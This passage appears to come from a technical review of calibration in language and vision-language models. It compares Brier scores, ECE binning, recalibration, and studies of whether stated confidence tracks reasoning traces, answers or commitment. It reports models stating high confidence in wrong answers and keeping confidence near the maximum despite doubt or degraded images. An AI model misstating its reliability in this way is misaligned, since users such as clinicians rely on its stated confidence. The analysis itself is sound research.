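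The objection holds for calibration error alone, but accuracy and average confidence together provide more information. If o1 was right 8% of the time and averaged 93% confidence, its average confidence in its wrong answers must have been at least 92%, even if it stated 100% for every right one. This is good evidence that it stated falsehoods confidently. For models with higher accuracy, the report should give the average confidence in wrong answers, along with the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

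### When accuracy and calibration rank models differently

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the Brier score's dependence on accuracy can affect a ranking. Its text-only benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The researchers asked 15 models each question three times, requesting an answer and a whole-number probability from 0 to 100 in JSON. A volunteer with internet access also answered every question, with one minute for each.

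The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy, $a$, as its confidence. This score equals $a(1-a)$.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
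| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, but five other models had a lower ECE. Claude's Brier score was 44% lower than it would have been if Claude had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, while Gemini's was 28% lower. Claude's stated confidence therefore added more information, and Gemini matched its Brier score by getting more answers right. The volunteer had the largest reduction, at 50%.

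Models with the same accuracy are easier to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a point of each other in accuracy, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213. Both models received the same questions and prompt, so the difference must come from their stated confidences. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by stating 69% confidence on every question.

The mix of questions also helps some models. A quarter of the questions have answers the model can't know, and according to the prompt, 25 means a random guess. A model can get a fairly good score by stating 25% on those questions and 95% on the calculations, without judging any individual answer. The results within each category are a better test of whether it can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

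Refusals also make scores harder to compare. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace a refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. This penalizes the model much less than recording a missing confidence as 100%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across models involved the wording of copyrighted books, so Nano's score partly reflects its developer's copyright policy.

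### The number and type of bins

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model states 81% confidence in half its answers and gets 95% of them right, and states 89% confidence in the other half and gets 75% right. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall between 80% and 90%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.14.

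Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because a bin with few answers will show a gap by chance. If a bin contains $m$ answers, each with a true chance $p$ of being right, and the model states exactly $p$, the expected gap is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If each answer in a bin has a 50% chance of being correct, the bin's observed accuracy will differ from 50% by an average of 4 percentage points with 100 answers and 9 with 20. The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

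ECEs are hard to compare on small benchmarks such as ConfidenceBench, where each run's ECE comes from at most 200 answers in ten bins. A perfectly calibrated model whose answers were spread evenly over the bins would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone. The figure would be lower if its answers clustered in a few bins, as they usually do. Even so, ECEs of 0.067, 0.069 and 0.086 are too close to rank three models. Replacing the bins with a smooth curve lowered the error for Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.069 to 0.059 but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 0.086 to 0.115. The gap between them more than tripled, although the answers and confidences were the same.

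Some researchers instead use bins that each hold the same number of answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration error with both kinds of bin for vision-language models that answer questions about medical images. For stated confidence on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, the models were badly overconfident, and the error was 0.243 with either kind of bin. After correction with a method described below, the error was 0.038 with equal-width bins and 0.109 with equal-sized ones. Chance may account for part of this difference, since equal-sized bins can split answers with the same confidence into smaller groups, whose accuracy varies more by chance.

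### One model with two scores

A model can have two quite different calibration scores even within a single paper. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* reports averages over ten image benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B. The untrained model has an ECE of 0.402 and an AUROC of 0.561 in the main results, but an ECE of 0.275 and an AUROC of 0.664 in a comparison with InternVL3.5-8B.

The ranking depends on which ECE figure is used for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-8B, with an ECE of 0.300, is worse calibrated than Qwen3-VL-8B by the lower figure and much better calibrated by the higher one. The apparent benefit of training also depends on this choice. The trained VL-Calibration model has an ECE of 0.081 on the same benchmarks, an improvement of 0.32 from the higher figure and 0.19 from the lower one.

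The paper's appendix explains only part of this. The researchers copied the benchmark values behind the higher figure from the evaluation in *VL-Calibration*, and those values do average 0.402. They give no source for the lower figure, but they may have measured it with their own prompt, which asks the model to describe the image briefly, reason, answer and state a single confidence from 0 to 10. *VL-Calibration* includes the prompt for its own method but not the one for the untrained model. The two figures could therefore differ because of the prompt, the sampled responses, the marking or the treatment of missing numbers.

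The higher figure also looks less reliable. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE can't exceed one minus its accuracy. The reported ECE exceeds this limit on four of the ten benchmarks. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the untrained model is right 51.4% of the time, so the limit is 0.486, but the reported ECE is 0.734.

Underconfidence can't plausibly explain the rest. Let $\bar c_1$ be the average confidence in right answers and $\bar c_0$ the average confidence in wrong ones. The ECE can't be larger than the average distance between confidence and outcome:

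$$\text{ECE} \le a\,(1-\bar c_1) + (1-a)\,\bar c_0$$

On Geo3K, this means average confidence would have to be at least 45 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. That is very unlikely, because the AUROC on Geo3K is 0.556, slightly better than chance. The accuracy and the ECE may come from different runs, or from two ways of marking the answers. The same model is 91.0% accurate on a set of counting questions outside the ten but has an ECE of 0.332, so the problem isn't limited to one benchmark.

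Nobody has shown that the prompt caused the gap between 0.402 and 0.275. But the gap is bigger than many reported differences between models, and a reader who saw only one of the two figures would have no reason to doubt it.

### Separating the format from the model

One way to compare confidence methods fairly is to apply them all to the same responses. Ma and colleagues did this with a Llama model's existing responses to text-only maths questions, using token probabilities to estimate confidence in four ways. Two methods averaged the token probabilities, one over the whole response and the other over the final answer alone. The third used the probability of "True" when the model had to say whether its answer was right. The fourth measured how much the answer's probabilities varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout).

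| Questions | Accuracy | ECE: whole response | ECE: answer only | ECE: "True" | ECE: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |

Accuracy is the same across each row, so differences within a row come from the method. Differences between the rows are harder to interpret because accuracy fell by 47 points. For the whole-response average, the ECE rose by 40 points, which suggests that the confidences barely changed. Dropout also benefits from tuning, since the researchers chose its rate separately for each model and dataset.

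The same design would work for stated confidence. A researcher could save the response up to the end of the answer, then add a percentage field to one copy, a 0–20 field to another and a confidence word to a third. In a similar test, Ma and colleagues found that adding the "True" question to the end of the original response gave about the same calibration as asking it in a new prompt, but required processing 88% less text. This design can't show how a format affects the answer itself, because every copy contains the same answer. If asking for a description of the image makes the model read the chart more carefully, the comparison won't include that benefit.

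Asking for the model's confidence in a fixed answer in a second turn also holds accuracy constant and works with closed models. However, as discussed earlier, the model may no longer have access to its reasoning trace.

Researchers need to test every model with every format to find out whether a format helps some models more than others. Han and colleagues did this on a small scale with GSM8K, giving all four OpenAI models the usual prompt and a version that also asked them to explain their confidence. With the second prompt, o3's calibration error fell from 24 to 9 points, although it never gave the explanation, while the other three models' errors stayed the same. The gap between o3 and o4-mini shrank from 21 points to 6. Either prompt alone would have given a misleading idea of how much the models differ.

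Byun and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on medical images, with eight open models from three families and more than eight ways of estimating confidence. They found no prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration, but the models differed clearly. When they measured confidence as agreement among 20 samples, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 60.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94%, while InternVL3-8B was right 61.8% of the time with an average confidence of 81%. The questions and method were the same and the accuracy was nearly the same, so the difference in ECE (0.340 against 0.204) must come from the confidence estimates.

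### Recalibrating on held-out answers

A model may use the scale badly but consistently, for example by writing 95% whenever its true chance is about 70%. Recalibration corrects this with a set of marked answers that the researchers keep separate from the final test. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $A$ and $B$ and replaces each confidence $c$ with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ac+B)}}$$

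If the fit gives $A = 4$ and $B = -3$, a stated 95% becomes 69% and a stated 60% becomes 35%. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never goes down.

In Byun and colleagues' study, Platt scaling reduced calibration error far more than changing the prompt did. Averaged over the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. The best prompt change, asking for several guesses, lowered the open-ended ECE only to 0.356.

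This is a good reason to recalibrate a model before using it, but the comparison is unequal because Platt scaling learns from graded answers to similar questions and the prompting methods didn't use any. Platt scaling also makes a low ECE easy to reach, since it would turn even random confidences into roughly the model's overall accuracy.

Recalibration helps with comparing models mainly because it removes most of the differences in how they use the scale. The models still differ in how well their confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which Platt scaling doesn't change as long as higher stated confidences map to higher corrected ones. On open-ended questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.710 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.614 for InternVL3-8B, both before and after scaling. Someone who can collect marked answers should therefore choose between these models mainly by accuracy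 and AUROC, and give little weight to their original ECEs.

Improving the ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score for how much an answer seems to depend on the image and fitted it jointly with the stated confidence. On the same open-ended questions, this raised the AUROC to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.742 for InternVL3-8B.

A calibration correction fitted to one model or set of questions may not work for another. Ma and colleagues tested this with token probabilities and isotonic regression. A correction fitted to a Llama model on GSM8K lowered its ECE by 0.209 on the harder GSMHard questions. A correction fitted on GSMHard raised the model's ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, probably because a correction learned where the model is usually wrong makes it underconfident where it is usually right. Applying a Qwen model's GSM8K correction to the Llama model on the same questions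 raised the ECE by 0.458.

The correction doesn't always need much data. Ma and colleagues saw large improvements with about 50 marked answers, and harder questions needed fewer marked answers than easy ones. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three mistakes in 50 answers, which is too few to learn how confident it is when wrong.

### What a comparable report should state

Two published calibration scores are comparable only if a reader can rule out the other explanations for the difference between them. For that, each report needs to include:

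- the exact model version, its reasoning setting, and whether it could use tools or work with the image while reasoning
- the full prompt and response schema for every model, including untrained baselines, and the formula that turns the response into a number between 0 and 1
- the version of the question set, how its creators selected the questions, and whether any of the tested models took part in that selection
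- the judge model or parser, the tolerance for numerical answers, and any known errors in the answer key
- the number of responses, refusals and missing confidences, with the score both including and excluding the missing ones
- accuracy and average confidence, with separate averages for right and wrong answers
- a calibration error with the number and type of bins, the Brier score and the AUROC, all from the same responses and with margins of error
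- the scores that the same answers would get with a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, and with random confidences
- for recalibrated scores, the number of marked answers used for fitting and where they came from

It is even more useful if researchers can publish the individual responses. With each answer's stated confidence and grade, readers can recompute the calibration score using any bins or any rule for handling missing confidence values, and can compare two models on the questions both answered.

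## Does the stated number depend on the reasoning written before it?

When the confidence field comes last, the model can use its whole reasoning trace, but it doesn't have to. It might write 90% because the question resembles ones it usually gets right. It would then write the same number however carefully it had read the June point in the museum chart.

Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its preceding reasoning in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026). Their main experiments compare Qwen3-VL-4B, which outputs one confidence score from 0 to 10, with a version trained by the method in *VL-Calibration*, which outputs separate scores for vision and reasoning. They replaced parts of the reasoning trace, hid it, and cut it short at points where the model expressed doubt.

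### Replacing parts of the trace

The researchers split each response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. They replaced one part, kept the other two, and recorded the probability the model gave to each number from 0 to 10. To compare the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ under two alternatives, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which averages two of the KL divergences introduced earlier:

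$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and the researchers treat anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. For example, if the model first gives "9" a probability of 90% and "8" 10%, and then gives them 60% and 40%, the JSD is about 0.06. The table shows how often there was almost no change on four sets of visual maths problems.

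| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The last row is the most worrying, because different answers to a question usually have different chances of being right. The first two rows are weaker evidence, because another model wrote the replacement descriptions and reasoning, with instructions to keep the same final answer and, for descriptions, to stay consistent with the image. Two accurate descriptions of the museum chart should produce the same confidence. Replacing the reasoning changed the untrained model's confidence in about four fifths of comparisons, so the number depends on the reasoning text in some way, but this experiment can't show whether it depends on the quality of that text.

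The comparison between the two models is also uneven because the researchers averaged the JSD of the trained model's two confidences. If a new description produced a JSD of 0.18 for the visual confidence and 0 for the reasoning confidence, the average would be 0.09, which counts as almost no change even though the visual confidence, which is the relevant one, changed. The gap was much smaller with 8-billion-parameter models, where replacing the description made almost no difference in 64–73% of comparisons before training and 70–79% after.

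JSD also doesn't account for how far apart two numbers are. If the example above had used 9 and 1 instead of 9 and 8, the JSD would still be 0.06, but the average confidence would have fallen from 82% to 58%.

### Hiding the trace

In the second experiment, the researchers left the trace in place but prevented later tokens from using a random 25%, 50% or 75% of it, and then all of it. The answer stayed visible. Average confidence fell modestly as they hid more of the trace, but rose again when they hid all of it. The trained model's confidence changed less than the untrained model's. The researchers conclude that the stated confidence does not meaningfully depend on the trace.

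Hiding part of a trace removes less information than it seems to, because tokens inside the trace could still draw on each other, and a visible token may carry information from a hidden one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that models store confidence information in this indirect way when they answer text-only questions. Gemma 3 27B gathered the information from the answer, stored it at the line break straight after the answer, and retrieved it when writing the confidence. Blocking the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote the confidence had no more effect than a control. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, the information was also spread across the trace, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

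Hiding the whole trace removes these routes, but it gives the model an answer that follows a long stretch of text it can't read, which is unlike anything in its training. The rise in confidence could be a reaction to that unfamiliar input. Kumaran and colleagues checked that their interventions kept the model's internal activity within its normal range, and the same check would be useful here. A trace with random gaps might also look like faulty reasoning, which is a reason for lower confidence, whereas hiding the whole trace leaves only the question, image and answer.

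### Confidence before and after "wait"

The third experiment used phrases of doubt that the models had generated themselves. The researchers searched the traces for phrases such as "wait", "actually", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the untrained model's 4,025 traces and in 57.2% of the trained model's 5,666. For each phrase, they made two versions of the trace, one ending just before the phrase and the other at the end of the sentence containing it. They then added the model's final answer to both versions and compared the two confidences.

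Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one. Neither model's confidence fell systematically. In one example, the untrained model's output contained six expressions of doubt and a wrong answer, with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

On this test, the trained model's confidence changed more often, moving by more than 0.02 in about half the cases. This doesn't fit well with the claim that calibration training weakens the link between stated confidence and the reasoning trace. But the researchers used only the trained model's reasoning confidence, so the two percentages measure slightly different things.

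It is also unclear how far confidence should fall. The second cut might come after "Wait, let me recheck the June point" but before the result of the check. Models routinely write such phrases. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three text-only models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of traces, the models proposed only one distinct answer, typically five to nine times. A word such as "wait" or "but" followed at least half of the proposals before the last one. If "wait" rarely leads to a different answer, it is only weak evidence of a mistake.

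Cheng and colleagues also found that stated confidence and rechecking depend partly on the same internal activity. They asked for a confidence after each proposed answer and calculated how the models' internal activity differed between high and low confidence. When they pushed the activity towards high confidence partway through a trace, the models went on to propose 4.2 fewer answers and their responses were about 1,300 tokens shorter on average. Without this intervention, though, the correlation between stated confidence and stopping was only 0.15.

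The best evidence that confidence can follow a trace also comes from text-only models. Yoon and colleagues stopped traces after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence. They used factual questions, on which more reasoning changed accuracy little. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination generally improved as the trace went on, while those of ordinary models did not improve consistently. In one trace, the answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but the confidence rose after the model wrote a supporting fact, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. The models in this study were four to eight times as large as the vision-language models that Yang and colleagues tested. The different results could come from model size, training or the use of images.

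### Two scores for trajectory grounding

Yang and colleagues use the term trajectory grounding for how much confidence depends on the particular trace, or trajectory, that produced the answer. They propose two scores for it, both calculated from the average confidence $\mu$, which is the probability-weighted mean of the numbers from 0 to 10, divided by ten.

The self-grounding score, TGS-self, compares a model's confidence with its own trace $\tau$ visible and with the whole trace hidden:

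$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr]$$

If average confidence is 85% with the trace and 80% without it, the score is 0.05. The researchers interpret a score near zero as a sign that the model does not use its trace.

The other score, TGS-pair, is the difference in confidence between a good trace and a bad one. To make the good traces, the researchers gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the image, the question and the correct answer, and asked it to describe the image and reason towards that answer. Each bad trace contains one error:

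- **Image description:** a smaller model replaced one observation, such as a count or a colour, with a false one.
- **Reasoning:** the smaller model inserted one arithmetic or logical error but kept the original answer.
- **Answer:** a fixed rule changed the option letter, altered the number or swapped yes and no.

The rest of the trace stayed the same. TGS-pair is the average over the three kinds of error, with 18,295 pairs of each kind from ten image benchmarks. A separate model, shown 400 pairs of each kind, picked out the faulty version 72% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so some of the errors are hard to notice or are not clear errors.

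| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration 4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration 8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

For the 8B model, training lowered the ECE from 0.402 to 0.081. The 0.402 is doubtful, as discussed earlier, but the improvement is large with either of the paper's figures for the untrained model. The self-grounding score also fell, from 0.079 to −0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to −0.005), and hiding the trace slightly raised the trained model's confidence. For the trained 4B model, the confidence interval for the self-grounding score includes zero.

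#### What TGS-self measures

A fall in TGS-self doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped reading its trace. Suppose half of the traces that lead to an answer are careful and right 90% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 50% of the time. A perfect judge would state 90% or 50% after reading the trace, and 70% if the trace were hidden. Reading the trace raises its confidence by 20 points half the time and lowers it by 20 points the other half, so its TGS-self is exactly 0. This holds in general, because averaging over the traces $r$ that could lead to the answer $a$ gives

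$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[P(y=1 \mid x, r, a)\bigr] = P(y=1 \mid x, a)$$

A positive score means only that traces raise confidence on average. In an overconfident model such as Qwen3-VL-8B, this increase may contribute to the overconfidence, so some of the fall from 0.079 could be an improvement. The average absolute change in confidence would be more informative, as would whether AUROC falls when the trace is hidden.

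#### What TGS-pair measures

A different weakness of TGS-pair is that the answer is correct in two of the three kinds of bad trace. In the museum example, a bad description might put June at 76,000 while the reasoning still subtracts 40,000 from 66,000 and gets 26,000. If the stated number is the chance that the answer is right, there is little reason for it to fall when the model also has the chart as input. A visual confidence should fall, but the untrained models don't output one.

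Even so, the scores are low. The 8B models responded mainly to changed answers, as expected if the stated confidence is about the answer. But the three parts average 0.084 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so if none of them is negative, the score for answers is at most about 0.25. Changing a correct answer to one that contradicts the reasoning above it would then have lowered confidence by at most about 25 points on average.

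The benchmark averages are only weak evidence that training reduced TGS-pair, because the confidence intervals before and after training overlap. The fall was much larger on GQA, a set of general image questions outside the ten benchmarks, where the 8B model's TGS-pair dropped from 0.145 to 0.011.

### Good calibration without reading the trace

A low ECE doesn't show that a model used its reasoning trace to set its confidence. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and gets 90% right, and 50 hard ones and gets 40% right. If it always states 90% confidence on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.77, about the same as VL-Calibration's 8B model, even though its confidence depends only on question difficulty. Yang and colleagues make the same point about ECE, so their results don't contradict the calibration scores.

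A researcher could rule out the effect of question difficulty by sampling many responses to the same question and comparing the stated confidence of the right and wrong ones. If confidence depended only on the question, both groups would have the same average.

It is also unclear how widely the findings apply. The researchers repeated the measurements on InternVL3.5-8B (0.046 for TGS-self and 0.069 for TGS-pair), but its language component is Qwen3-8B, so all the tested models belong to one language-model family. None has more than about 8 billion parameters. Calculating the scores also requires token probabilities and control over what the model can read, so outside researchers can't do it for most closed models.

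### Does confidence depend on the answer?

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found a similar problem in text-only models. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the confidence distributions, also using JSD. Most JSD values were close to zero, so confidence hardly changed with the answer. Kim and Kang also supplied models with answers and found that stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

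Kumaran and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. When they replaced the internal representation of the answer with an average from other questions, Gemma 3 27B's confidence fell from high to the lowest level. Confidence could depend on whether the model has a readable answer but not on whether that answer is good, which would explain part of the conflict. But Seo and colleagues also replaced answers with meaningless padding tokens, and the models' confidence stayed high. The two studies used different models and different kinds of replacement, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

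Seo and colleagues' remedy is to train models on pairs of answers. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ are the average confidences in the right and wrong answers, two of the training penalties are

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\mu_r - \mu_w)\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bigl|1 - (\mu_r + \mu_w)\bigr|$$

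The first penalty grows as the gap between the two confidences shrinks, and the second grows as their average moves away from 50%. With confidences of 90% and 80%, the penalties are 0.9 and 0.7. With 90% and 10%, they are 0.2 and 0. A third penalty pushes the two confidence distributions apart, and a fourth preserves the model's ability to answer questions.

The training used only about 1,000 to 2,000 pairs per model. On trivia questions, Gemma 2 9B's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062 and its AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774, with almost no change in accuracy. On logic questions, which the training did not include, its ECE fell from 0.391 to 0.119, but its AUROC rose only from 0.509 to 0.578. After training, replacing the answer with padding lowered confidence sharply, so the models had learned to use the answer.

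Seo and colleagues conclude that a main cause of overconfidence is that the model's stated confidence does not depend on its answer. The evidence for this is incomplete, because ConfTuner did about as well as their method without a specific penalty for this. ConfTuner trains confidence with a version of the Brier score, and on the trivia questions it gave Gemma an ECE of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.827.

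### Confidence as a sign of commitment

If the stated number depends only weakly on the trace and the answer, it may reflect how willing the model is to stand by what it wrote. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested this with text-only questions. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again, along with the trace if it was a reasoning model, and chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

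The stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without reasoning, the difference in AUROC was typically about 0.13 for confidence words and 0.20 for numbers. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models.

A difference like this could arise even if the number were purely an estimate of correctness, because the model might withhold answers below some confidence level. The study therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was correct. This suggests that part of the number has little to do with correctness, although token probabilities may not capture all the information the model has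 about its answer.

### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that calibration suits signals that work like measurements, such as token probabilities, but is the wrong standard for stated confidence. The paper treats "I'm 95% sure" as testimony, so a model that says this about an image is like a witness reporting what it saw. We judge witnesses partly by their reasons and by how they respond when something undermines those reasons.

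The paper proposes three standards. Confidence should fall when the grounds for it weaken, for example when a blur covers the June point. It should match the reasons given, so a model that writes "the June point is hard to read" shouldn't report 95% confidence. The model's reports should also be coherent across text and image.

As an illustration, the paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items, with noise, partly covered images, challenges in text, and pressure that offered no new evidence. A model's confidence should respond to the noise but not to the pressure. Claude gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly degraded, its confidence stayed near the maximum and did not fall as the visual evidence it cited weakened.

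With 30 items and one model, this can only illustrate the argument. High confidence may also be justified when an image is only mildly damaged. If Claude still classified 98% of slightly noisy images correctly, 98% would be the right number to state, even if it mentioned the noise.

Testimony and measurement also overlap more than the argument implies. When a weather forecaster tells the public there is a 70% chance of rain, we can still check how often it rains after such statements. Glenn Brier proposed his score for this purpose in 1950.

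However good the reasons sound, users still need the stated confidence to match how often the answers are correct, because a clinic may accept answers given at 95% confidence without review. But that match is measured over many answers, and a radiologist has to decide about one scan. If the model writes that the edge of a shadow is blurred and then states 95%, the radiologist has a reason to look again, even if the model is well calibrated over all the clinic's scans.
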